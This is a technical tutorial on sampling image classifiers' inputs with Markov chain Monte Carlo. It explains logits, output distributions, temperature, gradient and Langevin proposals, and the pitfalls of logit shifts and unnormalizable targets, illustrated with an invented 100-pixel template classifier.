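# Sampling a Classifier's Inputs with Markov Chain Monte Carlo to Learn What It Has Learned

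## Classifiers, logits and Markov chain Monte Carlo

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A classifier of handwritten digits, for example, takes a small grey image and outputs a score for each digit the image might show. Engineers usually train a classifier on labelled examples, then measure its accuracy on a test set of labelled examples that were not used in training. They can also check it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods for drawing random samples from distributions too large to write out. They choose a class, such as "1", and use MCMC to search all possible images for ones that the classifier treats as a "1". The samples can include images that nobody has ever collected.

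Test accuracy doesn't answer that question, because it covers only the images in the test set. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, trained two neural networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and the networks reached 97.8% and 100% accuracy on test images. The researchers then sampled from the space of all possible images. Among the hundreds of samples they drew for the first network, many had scores in the same range as real digits, but they found none that a person would recognize as a digit, which nobody could have inferred from the 97.8% accuracy. This is a less serious failure than it sounds, since the network had to answer "0" or "1" for every image and had been trained only on digits.

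Test sets also contain too few useful examples even when the question is only about realistic images. In *Bayes-TrEx*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020) searched the 10,000 test images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, for ambiguous images, meaning those for which their classifier gave two digits 40 to 60% confidence each. They found 12, covering 10 of the 45 possible pairs of digits, whereas their sampler produced ambiguous images for 38 pairs. The classifier also disagreed with the label on 84 test images with at least 85% confidence. When they relabelled these by hand, they found that 60 had been mislabelled, which left 24 real mistakes to study. In CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, none of the 15,000 test images made the classifier wrongly report two cylinders with high confidence, but the sampler found scenes that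 did.

### Logits, softmax and the input space

A neural-network classifier computes a number for each class before it gives any probabilities. These numbers are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, and the sum runs over all the classes. If an image has a logit of 2 for "1" and 0 for "0", the probability of "1" is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), or 7.39 / 8.39, about 0.88. A classifier with two classes needs only a single logit z, and the probability of "1" is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The classifier predicts "1" when z is positive and "0" when z is negative. The networks of Liu and colleagues use a single logit.

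Samplers often use the logit because the probability flattens out at the extremes. Logits of 10 and 18 both give a probability that rounds to 1.000, so two images with very different logits can have almost the same probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave another reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. A search for an image with a high probability of "dog" can succeed by lowering the logits of all the other classes, without making the image any more like a dog. They also tried optimizing the probability, and the pictures were worse. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) suspected a different cause in the supplementary materials to *Plug & Play Generative Networks*. The slope of the softmax probability vanishes as the probability nears zero, so a search can't tell which changes to the image would raise it. They use the logarithm of the probability instead.

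Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, point out that adding the same number to all of an image's logits does not change its softmax probabilities. Ordinary training on labels therefore does not determine how high an image's logits should be overall. Two classifiers could agree on the probabilities for every image and still have different logits, and a sampler that favours a high logit for "1" would produce different images from each. A classifier with a single logit does not have this problem, because z and the probability determine each other.

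The input space is the set of all inputs the classifier could receive. An MNIST image has 784 pixels (28 by 28), each with one of 256 grey levels, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁸. A computer that had checked a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10²⁷ of them. Listing every input is possible only for toy problems. Liu and colleagues listed all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) images of 5 by 5 black or white pixels and used the list to check their sampler. Picking possible MNIST images at random doesn't help either, because nearly all of them look like television static, and those that look like digits are far too rare to turn up by chance.

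### How the sampler walks

A sampler needs a target distribution, which sets how probable each image x should be among the samples. A common choice is to make the probability π(x) proportional to exp(z(x)/T), where z(x) is the logit of the class under study and T is a number called the temperature. At T = 1, an image is about 2.7 times as probable as one whose logit is lower by one. Lowering T makes this ratio larger. Calculating the probabilities themselves would require dividing exp(z(x)/T) by its sum over all 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images, which has too many terms to compute.

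The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm gets by without it. Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published the original version in 1953, out of work at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and W. K. Hastings generalized it in 1970. Robert (2015), in *The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, likens the method to visiting a museum during a blackout and studying a painting with a small torch. The visitor never has the whole canvas in view but can move the beam along until every part has had its turn. For images, the procedure goes like this:

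1. Start from any image x.
2. Make a candidate x′ by changing x a little at random. The rule for doing so is the proposal, and q(x′|x) is the chance that it leads from x to x′.
3. Accept the candidate with probability A = min{1, [π(x′) q(x|x′)] / [π(x) q(x′|x)]}.
4. On acceptance, x′ becomes the current image. On rejection, x stays and goes into the record a second time. Return to step 2.

The resulting sequence is a Markov chain, meaning that each step depends only on the current image and not on the earlier ones. Since π appears in the formula only as a ratio, the impossible sum cancels. The two q terms correct for proposals that lead from x to x′ more readily than they lead back. When the chances are equal both ways, q cancels too, and with the target above the rule shrinks to

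A = min{1, exp((z(x′) − z(x)) / T)}.

In an invented example, the current image has a logit of 2.0 for "1", and T = 1. The proposal picks one of the 784 pixels at random and gives it one of the 255 other grey levels, so the chance of any particular change is 1 in 199,920, and the chance of reversing it is the same. Here it picks a black pixel near the left edge and turns it light grey. The classifier gives the altered image a logit of 1.4, so the acceptance probability is exp(1.4 − 2.0) = exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the change if the number is below 0.55. Otherwise, the pixel goes back to black and the old image counts as a sample again. If the logit had risen to 2.3, the ratio would have been 1.35 and the computer would have accepted the change without a draw. At T = 0.1, the same drop from 2.0 to 1.4 would have had an acceptance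 probability of exp(−6), about 1 in 400.

The acceptance rule produces the right distribution even though it accepts some changes for the worse. If two images differ in one pixel and the better one is three times as probable under the target, the chain accepts every proposed move from the worse image to the better and a third of the proposed moves the other way. When the chain is at the better image three times as often, it moves equally often in both directions, so the proportions stay the same. This is called detailed balance, and the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) uses it to show that the acceptance rule is valid. The chain must also be able to reach every image that has a positive probability under the target. Single-pixel changes make this possible, since at most 784 of them turn any image into any other.

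### Burn-in and correlated samples

This method guarantees the right proportions only in the long run. The first images in the chain mostly reflect where it started, so practitioners discard them as "burn-in". It is hard to know how long the burn-in should be because, as Robert notes, there are very few settings in which anyone can determine when a chain has reached its target distribution.

The remaining samples are not independent, because consecutive images differ by at most one pixel. Statisticians account for this with an effective sample size, which is the number of steps divided by 1 + 2Σρₖ, where ρₖ is the correlation between values k steps apart. If the divisor is 1,000, a million steps carry about as much information as 1,000 independent draws. A crude way to reduce the correlation is to keep only widely spaced images. Liu and colleagues saved one sample every 50,000 pixel changes,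 or about 64 changes per pixel on average.

Small steps cause a less obvious problem, which Robert demonstrates on a one-dimensional target with several separate humps. With proposals of up to 1 unit in either direction, the chain rejected about half of them, and after 10,000 steps its histogram fitted the target. With moves of at most 0.1, the chain took more than 9,000 different values, so it accepted nearly every proposal, but it properly explored only one hump. A high acceptance rate can therefore be a bad sign. *A pedestrian's approach to Bayesian methods for inverse problems* (2026) explains that when the rate is close to one, the chain tends towards the random walk that the proposal would produce by itself. The same introduction gives 44% as the best rate in one dimension and around 23% in many dimensions. Robert cautions that the theory behind such figures assumes a bell-shaped target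 in very many dimensions, and there is little reason to think a neural network's logits have that shape. A chain that alters one pixel at a time takes very small steps, so some samplers use gradient proposals, in which the slope of the logit guides the choice of pixel.

### Climbing to a maximum

An older way of asking what a network responds to involves no sampling at all. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, called it activation maximization. It looks for the input x that makes the output h(x) of one chosen unit of a network as large as possible:

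x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The condition fixes the overall size of the input at ρ, so the search cannot raise h just by making the pixels brighter. Erhan and colleagues began with an image of random pixels and computed the gradient of h, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises h fastest. They moved the image a step in that direction, rescaled it to the average size of a training example, and repeated until h stopped rising by much. They did this for units inside networks trained on MNIST digits and on 12-by-12 patches of natural images. From nine random starting images, most runs reached roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because h is such a complicated function. On 20-by-20 patches, the runs no longer reached the same pattern so consistently.

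Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to the class scores of a network trained on photographs in 1,000 categories, replacing the fixed size with a penalty on large pixel values. Later work found the results repetitive. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, an improved version of the method kept returning a close-up of a single plant against a green background, whereas real photographs of cardoons vary much more. Nguyen and colleagues attributed this partly to the absence of noise, because a search that only climbs cannot leave a peak.

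A maximum is the single input with the highest output, whether or not other inputs resemble it. A sample is a random draw from the target distribution, so a kind of input that has a tenth of the target's probability will make up about a tenth of a good set of samples, even if its outputs are far below the highest.

Erhan and colleagues could compare maxima with samples because one of their networks also allowed sampling. The samples looked like digits, while the maxima looked more like parts of digits. People looking at a maximum see a pattern and have to work out which inputs would contain it, whereas with a batch of samples they see whole inputs and have to work out what those inputs share. Erhan and colleagues considered the two complementary, but thought the maxima might describe a single unit more accurately, since the other units in the network also shape a sample.

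### From 2009 to the present

Activation maximization dates from 2009, and its application to class scores from 2013. In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues added noise and a learned image generator, which turned activation maximization into an approximate sampler of realistic pictures, without the accept-or-reject step. Grathwohl and colleagues showed in 2019 that the logits of any classifier define an energy-based model, a distribution in which the probability of an input is proportional to exp(−energy). The energy of an image paired with a class is minus the logit for that class. In 2020 Booth and colleagues sampled from level sets, the inputs to which a classifier gives some chosen confidence, such as 50% for each of two digits. In 2023 Liu and colleagues sampled the whole output distribution, which records how many inputs give each logit value. In December 2023 *Evaluation of human-model prediction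 difference on the Internet Scale of Data* added human judgements of the sampled inputs, and in 2025 Liu, Li and colleagues published the journal version under the title *OmniInput*.

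## The output distribution and what makes an input representative

The output distribution is a count. For each logit value z, it gives the number of inputs in the whole input space to which the classifier assigns that value. In symbols,

ρ(z) = Σₓ δ(z − f(x))

Here f(x) is the classifier's logit for input x, and the sum runs over every possible input. The term δ is 1 when the number in brackets is zero and 0 otherwise, so each input adds one to the count at its logit. In practice, samplers count inputs in narrow logit bins because two images rarely have exactly the same logit.

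The counts are so large that researchers work with their natural logarithm, the entropy S(z) = ln ρ(z). When S drops by 1, the number of inputs drops by a factor of about 2.7. For MNIST images, S is at most 784 × ln 256, or about 4,347, which is the logarithm of the number of possible images. S is zero when only one image has logit z.

Physicists call the same count the density of states. In a magnet, for example, a configuration consists of the directions of all the atomic spins, and an energy function assigns each configuration a single number. In Liu and colleagues' analogy, an image is a configuration and its logit is the energy. Their sampler adapts one from Wang and Landau's *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models*, which explains why counting by energy is feasible. As a system grows, the number of configurations rises exponentially, but in the models they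 study the number of energy levels rises only in proportion to the system's size. A sampler can therefore visit every level while visiting only a tiny fraction of the configurations.

The analogy with physics is loose. Liu and colleagues point out that the energy functions physicists study are fairly simple and symmetric, unlike neural networks. Physicists can also learn a lot from the number of states at each energy alone, because many measurable quantities depend only on the energy, whereas someone studying a classifier also wants to see the images. In machine learning, "density of states" can also refer to a count of networks rather than inputs. *Density of states in neural networks*, a 2024 paper, counts the settings of a network's weights that give each value of the training loss.

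### A classifier with 100 pixels

For an invented classifier, ρ(z) can be worked out exactly. Its images have 100 pixels, each either +1 (white) or −1 (black). The classifier compares an image x with a fixed picture t, the template, which might be a crude drawing of a "1":

f(x) = 0.2 × Σᵢ xᵢtᵢ

Each pixel that matches the template adds 0.2 to the logit, and each mismatch subtracts 0.2. An image with k matches has a logit of 0.4k − 20, so the logits run from −20 for the template's negative to 20 for the template itself. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, but only 101 logit values.

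The number of images at each logit value is the number of ways to choose which k pixels match. About 10²⁹ images have a logit of 0, and about 1.4 × 10²⁸ have a logit of 4, which requires 60 matching pixels. Only 79,375,496 images have a logit of 18 or more, about 6 in every 10²³, so finding one by random sampling would take around 10²² draws.

This count differs from the classifier's probabilities, which describe one image at a time. An image with a logit of 4 gets a probability of 98%, whether ten other images have the same logit or 10²⁸ do.

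The output distribution ρ(z) also differs from a histogram of logits on a test set, although the two have the same horizontal axis. The histogram estimates how often each logit occurs when images follow their real-world frequencies, p(x), while the output distribution gives every possible image the same weight. If the template classifier received only clean copies of the template, the histogram would have a single spike at 20, where ρ is smallest. The data density p(x) doesn't depend on the classifier, so retraining the classifier changes ρ(z) but not p(x).

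### Choosing a target

Nobody can look at 10²⁸ images, so a researcher has to decide which few hundred to draw. A representative input is a typical draw from some target distribution, and the word means little until someone says which target. Four choices are common:

- Every input with a logit close to some value z has the same probability, and all others have none. A representative input is then typical of all possible inputs with that logit.
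- The probability is proportional to exp(f_c(x)/T), where f_c is the logit for class c. Here the samples reflect a compromise between how high a logit is and how many inputs have it.
- The probability is proportional to p(x) × p(c|x), where p(x) is a prior over inputs and p(c|x) is the classifier's probability for class c. By Bayes' rule, this gives the inputs that people would both encounter and see classified as c, in the proportions in which they would encounter them.
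- The sampler draws from the prior but keeps to inputs with a chosen confidence, as Booth and colleagues' level-set sampler does approximately. If the confidence is split evenly between two classes, a representative input is a typical borderline case.

The first two targets both give equal probability to images with the same logit. If a researcher sorts samples from exp(f_c(x)/T) into narrow logit bins, each bin therefore holds a fair draw from all the images with logits in that range, and the temperature only affects how many samples land in each bin. A prior removes this equality. Under a realistic prior, a handwritten digit can be many orders of magnitude more probable than a patch of static with the same logit.

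### Temperature and the slope of the entropy

With the target exp(f(x)/T), the chance of drawing a particular logit z is proportional to the number of inputs that have it, times the weight of each:

P(z) ∝ ρ(z) × exp(z/T) = exp(S(z) + z/T)

The most probable logit is the one at which S(z) + z/T is largest. At that point its slope is zero, so

S′(z) = −1/T

Below this logit, the weight of each image grows faster with z than the number of images falls, so samples drift upwards. Above it, the reverse happens. At an infinite temperature the slope is zero, so samples cluster around the peak of ρ(z), as they would if the sampler picked images at random. Physicists define temperature by the same relation with the opposite sign, because physical systems give more weight to low energies and this target gives more weight to high logits.

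The entropy must also curve downwards at that logit. If it curves upwards, the solution to the equation is the least probable logit between two peaks, and a sampler tends to skip that range of logits at any temperature.

For the template classifier, the target splits into a separate factor for each pixel, because the logit is a sum over pixels. Each pixel matches the template, independently of the others, with probability

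1 / (1 + exp(−0.4/T))

At T = 1 this is 0.599. The mean logit is 20 × (2 × 0.599 − 1), or 3.95 using the unrounded value, and the corresponding confidence is about 98%. The slope confirms this result. With about 60 matches, one more match multiplies the number of images by roughly 40/60, or 0.67, which changes the logarithm of that number by about −0.4. The same match raises the logit by 0.4, so the slope is −1, as the formula requires.

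Yet a typical sample looks like noise. About 40 of its 100 pixels differ from the template, and nearly 3% of random images match the template in 60 or more pixels. The classifier is confident because, unlike a person looking for a shape, it adds up a little evidence from every pixel. At T = 0.1, each pixel's probability of matching the template rises to 98%, so a typical sample has about two wrong pixels.

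The template almost never turns up at T = 1, even though it is the most probable single image. It is about 9 million times as probable as any particular image with 60 matches, but there are 1.4 × 10²⁸ such images, so the template accounts for only about 5 in 10²³ samples. Grathwohl and colleagues explain that, in general, samples come from the "typical set", the region that holds most of the total probability, and that an input can have a very high probability density and still be nearly impossible to draw. An input that maximizes the logit is therefore a poor guide to what a sampler will return.

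The table compares several targets for the template classifier. Two rows use an invented prior under which people encounter only copies of the template and its negative, equally often, and each pixel in a copy has a 5% chance of being flipped.

| Target | Typical number of matching pixels | Typical logit |
|---|---|---|
| All images equally probable | 50 | 0 |
| Proportional to the class probability, with no prior | 53 | 1.2 |
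| exp(f/T) at T = 1 | 60 | 3.9 |
| exp(f/T) at T = 0.1 | 98 | 19.3 |
| Equal weights among images with a logit of 18 | 95 | 18 |
| Prior times class probability | 95 | 18 |
| Prior, restricted to 50% confidence | 50 | 0 |
| The maximum, without sampling | 100 | 20 |

Someone who saw only the samples at T = 1 might conclude that the classifier had learned nothing recognizable, while someone who saw only the samples from the same classifier at T = 0.1 might conclude that it responds to clean drawings of a "1". The 50% row could also mislead. Its borderline images look like noise because the invented prior depends only on the number of matches, so it gives equal probability to all images that match in exactly 50 pixels. A prior learned from real digits could give higher probability to images that look like something between two digits.

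Sampling at one temperature also covers only a narrow range of logits. At T = 1, about 95% of the template classifier's samples have logits between 0 and 8, and centring the logits on 18 requires a temperature of about 0.136. Wang and Landau describe the same problem in physical systems, where researchers traditionally needed a separate run for each temperature. Estimating ρ(z) directly is appealing largely because, once it is known, a single sum gives the logit distribution at any temperature, with no further sampling.

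The entropy can be much steeper for real networks. Liu and colleagues estimated that S falls by about 5,500 between the most common logit of their first network, near −55, and a logit of 18. That estimate must be too large, because entropy can differ by at most 4,347 for MNIST images. But even if the true fall were a tenth of the estimate, the average slope would be about −7.5. A sampler at T = 1 would then probably stay close to −55, well below the logits of real digits, which began at about −20.

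### Should every input count equally?

The definition of ρ(z) gives a random array of grey pixels the same weight as a handwritten digit. *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* defends this choice with the principle of "equal a priori probabilities" from statistical physics. It argues that when nobody knows what users will send to a classifier, no input deserves more weight than any other.

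I think the practical case is stronger than the appeal to physics.

Researchers who sample this way don't have to collect images, so their collection methods can't bias the result. They also don't need a second model to judge which images are realistic, so they avoid mixing that model's errors with the classifier's. Two classifiers with the same input format have the same population of inputs, and if the input space is small enough, researchers can check the counts by listing every input.

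The obvious objection is that almost none of these inputs will ever occur. Even a very high or very low error rate over the whole input space therefore doesn't show how often a classifier will fail in use. Users don't send random pixels, even if they are free to send anything, and attackers look for particular failures rather than average ones. The same paper concedes much of this in its discussion. Training teaches a classifier the probability of each class for inputs like those in the training set. To handle the entire input space, it would also have to learn which inputs are plausible.

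Equal weighting also depends on how a file format stores an image. One format might store each pixel's brightness directly, while another stores its square root. If every stored value is equally likely, 25% of pixels in the first format and 50% in the second will be darker than a quarter of full brightness. Weighting all images equally therefore means something different in each format, even though both can show the same pictures. Physicists can justify their principle by the success of its predictions, but no comparable experiment exists for arrays of pixels.

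A researcher can keep the equal weights but use a smaller set of inputs, because the definition of ρ(z) works for any set. In the 2025 journal version, Liu and colleagues describe the input space as "internet-scale data". Images on the internet are a tiny and very unusual part of all pixel arrays, so counting them equally is a different target from counting all arrays equally. Equal weights over all arrays are suitable for learning how many inputs a classifier gets wrong, but a researcher needs a prior to learn how often it will go wrong in use.

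### Many classes and the shift g(x)

So far the classifier has had a single logit. With more classes, a researcher has to decide what "the logit for class c" measures. When Grathwohl and colleagues read the logits as energies, the joint probability of input x and class y is

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

where Z is the total over all inputs and classes. Adding up the classes gives a density for the input alone, p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) / Z. Dividing the joint probability by this density cancels Z and gives back the ordinary softmax. Rearranged, the same relation reads

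exp(f_c(x)) = p(c|x) × Σ_y exp(f_y(x))

A sampler that targets a high raw logit therefore favours inputs with both a high probability of class c and a large sum over all the classes. The sum acts as a prior implicit in the classifier, and ordinary training on labels does not determine it.

As *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, adding the same constant to the energy of every input doesn't change the density, because Z absorbs it. If a shift g(x) varies from input to input, adding it to every logit still leaves the predictions and the training loss unchanged, but it multiplies the target exp(f_c(x)) by exp(g(x)), so the sampler draws inputs with high g more often. In *Generative Modeling of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dai, Lu and Wu (2014) sampled from q(x) × exp(f_c(x)), where q is a reference distribution over images, and observed that changing g amounts to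 changing q.

The template classifier shows how severe this problem can be. We can give it two logits, 0.1 × Σxᵢtᵢ for "template" and the negative of that for "not template". Their difference is the old logit, so the predictions don't change. Suppose we then add g(x) = 2 × Σxᵢuᵢ to both logits, where u is any other picture, such as a face. The classifier's probabilities still don't change for any of the 2¹⁰⁰ images, but samples from exp(f) for either class now match the face in about 98% of their pixels.

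Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". They were concerned with the gradient of a logit, which researchers use to mark the pixels that matter to a classifier and some samplers use to choose their next change. Adding the same function g of the input to every logit adds the gradient of g to each logit's gradient. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect with an altered image network. The alteration badly distorted maps of the important pixels computed from the logits but did not change those computed from the softmax outputs.

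Ordinary classifiers don't have a face added to their logits, yet their gradients tend to have recognizable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that this is because the hidden density happens to resemble the density of real images. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, by adding a training term that pulled the hidden density towards the data. This made the gradients more structured and more useful as explanations, but lowered accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%. Pushing the density away from the data made the gradients less structured and less useful. The experiment supports a link between the hidden density and the gradients, but it remains their conjecture that ordinary training produces the resemblance by itself. If they are right, recognizable samples from a raw logit may reflect what training images look like in general more than what the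 classifier uses to tell classes apart.

The blog post *Classifiers as generators* treats the sum over the classes as an estimate of how realistic an image is. Maximizing the probability of "0" in an MNIST classifier produced an unrecognizable image with 99.9% confidence. Rewarding a large sum as well as a high logit for "0" produced a somewhat recognizable zero. The post's interpretation of the sum may hold for this network, but it can't hold for classifiers in general, because adding a shift g(x) to every logit can change the sum by any amount without affecting anything that training on labels measures.

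The simplest way to avoid the problem is to sample from a quantity in which g cancels. One is the log-odds of class c against all the others:

ln[p(c|x) / (1 − p(c|x))] = f_c(x) − ln Σ_{j≠c} exp(f_j(x))

With two classes this is the difference between the two logits, which is why a binary classifier's single logit doesn't have the problem. With more classes, the difference between two logits is also unaffected by g, but it leaves out the other classes. If an image has logits of 5 for "1", −5 for "7" and 20 for "4", its logit for "1" is 10 higher than its logit for "7", but its probability of being a "1" is about 3 in 10 million. The class probability is also unaffected by g, but it barely differs between images once it is close to 1.

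These quantities give different samples even in the template example. Before the face is added, samples match the template in about 55 pixels when drawn using the raw logit for "template", 60 using the logit difference, and 53 using the class probability. Removing g doesn't make samples realistic, since the log-odds only compare classes.

Researchers can instead train the classifier so that g has a definite meaning. Grathwohl and colleagues trained their joint energy-based model to fit the density of the images as well as the labels. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, it reached 92.9% accuracy, against 95.8% for a comparable standard classifier. The learned density was only moderately good at identifying images that belonged in the data. The model gave a CIFAR-10 image a higher density than a photograph of a house number 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.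 A score based on how steeply the density changes around an image, meant to detect whether the image lies in the typical set, raised this to 83%.

Xie, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *A Theory of Generative ConvNet*, fix the shift by assuming that one of the classes is random noise with a known distribution. They set that class's logit to zero for every image. Adding any g(x) to all the logits would break this rule, so each of the other logits measures how much more probable an image is under its class than under the noise, up to a constant for each class.

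### When the total is infinite

A target proportional to exp(f(x)) is a probability distribution only if the total of exp(f(x)) over all inputs is finite. Grathwohl and colleagues write that any function from inputs to single numbers can serve as an energy, and *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) adds the necessary condition that normalization must be possible in principle. For images with 256 grey levels, the total is always finite because the sum has a finite number of terms. But some samplers treat pixels as continuous numbers, and if their values are unbounded, the total can be infinite.

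*Relational Neural Markov Random Fields* (2021) gives the simplest example, a network whose output is a linear function of its input. If f(x) = x and x can be any real number, exp(x) grows without limit and the area under it is infinite. Many image classifiers behave like this far from their training data. They use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and every logit is a linear function of the pixels within each region.

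Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to prove that multiplying all the pixel values of almost any image by an ever larger number drives the probability of one class towards 1. The scaled image eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and never leaves it. In that region the logits change at constant rates, so one class's logit exceeds the others by a growing margin. The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, a condition that very likely holds in a normally trained network.

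For a binary classifier, the logit therefore goes to plus or minus infinity along almost every such path. If it goes to plus infinity over even a narrow cone of directions, exp(f(x)) has an infinite integral. The class probability does too, because it stays close to 1 throughout a cone of infinite volume. The theorem guarantees less about raw logits in a classifier with many classes, since one logit can grow relative to the others while all of them fall. It also doesn't apply to every kind of network. Hein and colleagues showed that in a radial basis function network, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored examples, the class probabilities become nearly equal far from the training data.

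One remedy is to confine each pixel to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. A ReLU network's logits are bounded within that range, so the total is finite, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply there. The network can still give wrong answers with high confidence, and the limits of the range can affect the samples. If a logit rises by 100 as a pixel goes from 0 to 1, most samples at T = 1 will have that pixel within about 0.01 of the upper limit.

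The other remedy is a prior that falls off faster than the logit can rise. Xie and colleagues multiply exp(f(x)) by a Gaussian, whose logarithm falls with the square of the distance from the centre and so eventually outweighs any linear increase. They point out that without the Gaussian, their model's density would not be integrable. The Gaussian's width strongly affects where the samples fall. If f(x) = x and the Gaussian is centred on zero, the samples centre on 1 with a standard deviation of 1, but on 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the value Dai and colleagues used to sample from trained image networks.

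## How a sampler changes an input: random, gradient and Langevin proposals

A target distribution sets which images a sampler should return, but the chain can only return images that its proposals reach. The simplest proposal gives one random pixel a random new value. Most possible images look like static, and changing one pixel of static produces more static with almost the same logit. The chain needs a long series of helpful changes to reach a rare image with a high logit, and few random proposals are helpful.

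The output distribution limits how often random changes can raise the logit. Suppose one logit bin holds 1,000 times as many images as the bin above it. Every MNIST image allows 199,920 single-pixel changes, and every change has a reverse. The changes from the lower bin to the upper one therefore can't outnumber all the changes that start in the upper bin, so on average at most 1 in 1,000 random changes from the lower bin leads to the upper one. For Liu and colleagues' first network, even the cautious figure of −7.5 for the slope of the entropy puts this limit at about 1 in 1,800 for each unit of logit.

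An acceptance rule that favours rare images doesn't help much if the proposals never include them. Liu and colleagues combined random pixel changes with a rule that favours logit values the chain has rarely visited. After 60 million steps, which took about ten days, the chain had explored only logits from around −55 to −53. When they used the network's gradient to choose the changes, the chain reached positive logits in its first round of sampling.

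Once the chain has found a good image, the sampler also rejects most random proposals. At a temperature of about 0.136, the 100-pixel template classifier's samples match the template in about 95 pixels. At that point, 95 of the 100 possible changes make the match worse, and the sampler accepts each of those with a probability of 1 in 19, so it rejects about 90% of all proposals.

### Langevin steps and their correction

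If pixels can take any value, a sampler can use the gradient to change all of them at once. The Langevin algorithm does this with the step

x′ = x + (α/2) ∇log π(x) + √α ξ

Here π is the target distribution, α is the step size and ξ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise for every pixel. With the target exp(f(x)/T), the gradient ∇log π(x) is ∇f(x)/T, because the normalizing constant, an intractable sum over all images, doesn't depend on x. The gradient term moves the image towards higher logits, and the noise keeps it from settling on a peak.

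The formula is exact only for infinitely small steps. If the target is a one-dimensional bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the gradient term is −x, so the step becomes x′ = (1 − α/2)x + √α ξ. After many steps, the variance of the samples is 1/(1 − α/4) instead of 1, which is 1.03 for α = 0.1 and 1.33 for α = 1. When α is 4 or more, the variance grows without limit.

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, or MALA, removes this error by treating the step as a proposal that the sampler may reject. The chance of proposing x′ from x follows from the Gaussian noise:

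q(x′|x) ∝ exp(−‖x′ − x − (α/2) ∇log π(x)‖² / (2α))

The sampler puts this into the usual Metropolis–Hastings acceptance formula. It needs the gradient at x′ as well as at x, because the formula depends on how likely the reverse step would be. In the bell-curve example, a long enough MALA chain has a variance of exactly 1 at any step size.

Many image samplers leave out the correction. Nguyen and colleagues accepted every step because MALA's acceptance probability approaches 1 as the steps shrink, and they found that moderate steps still gave reasonable samples. But without the correction, the samples come from a somewhat different distribution, and the size of the difference is usually unknown. When MALA's steps are far too large, the collapsing acceptance rate is a useful warning. An uncorrected chain keeps moving without that warning, and the images it produces may look fine.

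Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes longer moves. It treats the image as a particle rolling over a landscape whose height is −log π(x), so that probable images lie in the valleys. The sampler gives the particle a random momentum p, then follows its path for a number of small steps, using the gradient as the force. Along an exact path, the total energy

H(x, p) = −log π(x) + ‖p‖²/2

stays constant. The computed path is only approximate, so the sampler accepts its end point with probability min{1, exp(H(x, p) − H(x′, p′))}. A path can end far from where it began and still have a good chance of acceptance, but every small step along it costs another gradient. With only one step, the method is the same as MALA. A version called the No-U-Turn sampler ends the path when it starts to turn back on itself.

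### When the noise doesn't match the step

In the Langevin formula, a single number α sets both the gradient step and the noise. Researchers who sample from neural networks often choose the two separately:

x′ = x + (α/2) ∇f(x) + σ ξ

To find out what this chain samples from, we can compare it with a correct Langevin step for the target exp(f(x)/T). If the correct step has size s, its gradient term is (s/2T) ∇f(x) and its noise has variance s. Matching the noise gives s = σ². Matching the gradient terms then gives σ²/(2T) = α/2, so

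T = σ²/α

For small steps, the mismatched chain therefore behaves like a correct chain at a different temperature. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point in words.

The settings for joint energy-based models show how large the effect can be. Grathwohl and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. One appendix gives a step size of 1 and multiplies the gradient by the whole step size, while another gives a step size of 2 and multiplies the gradient by half of it. Both amount to adding the full gradient, so α in the formula above is 2, and

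T = 0.01² / 2 = 0.00005

In *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*, Knopov (2026) checked the settings against the official code and gave the same gradient coefficient and noise. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the sampler resets any value outside that range to the nearest limit.

At T = 1, lowering an image's log-density by 0.001 barely changes its probability. At T = 0.00005, the same difference makes it about 485 million times less probable. At one point in Knopov's replication, CIFAR-10 photographs had an average log-density only 0.054 higher than house-number photographs. Going by these averages, a CIFAR-10 photograph would be about 5.5% more probable than a house-number photograph at T = 1, but exp(1,080) times more probable at the effective temperature of 0.00005.

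Restoring the correct ratio isn't easy. With the full gradient, sampling at T = 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.41, which would obscure the picture. Keeping the noise at 0.01 would require a gradient step 20,000 times smaller, so the chain would hardly follow the gradient. Grathwohl and colleagues reduced the noise for this reason and acknowledge that the result is no longer a "valid MCMC sampler".

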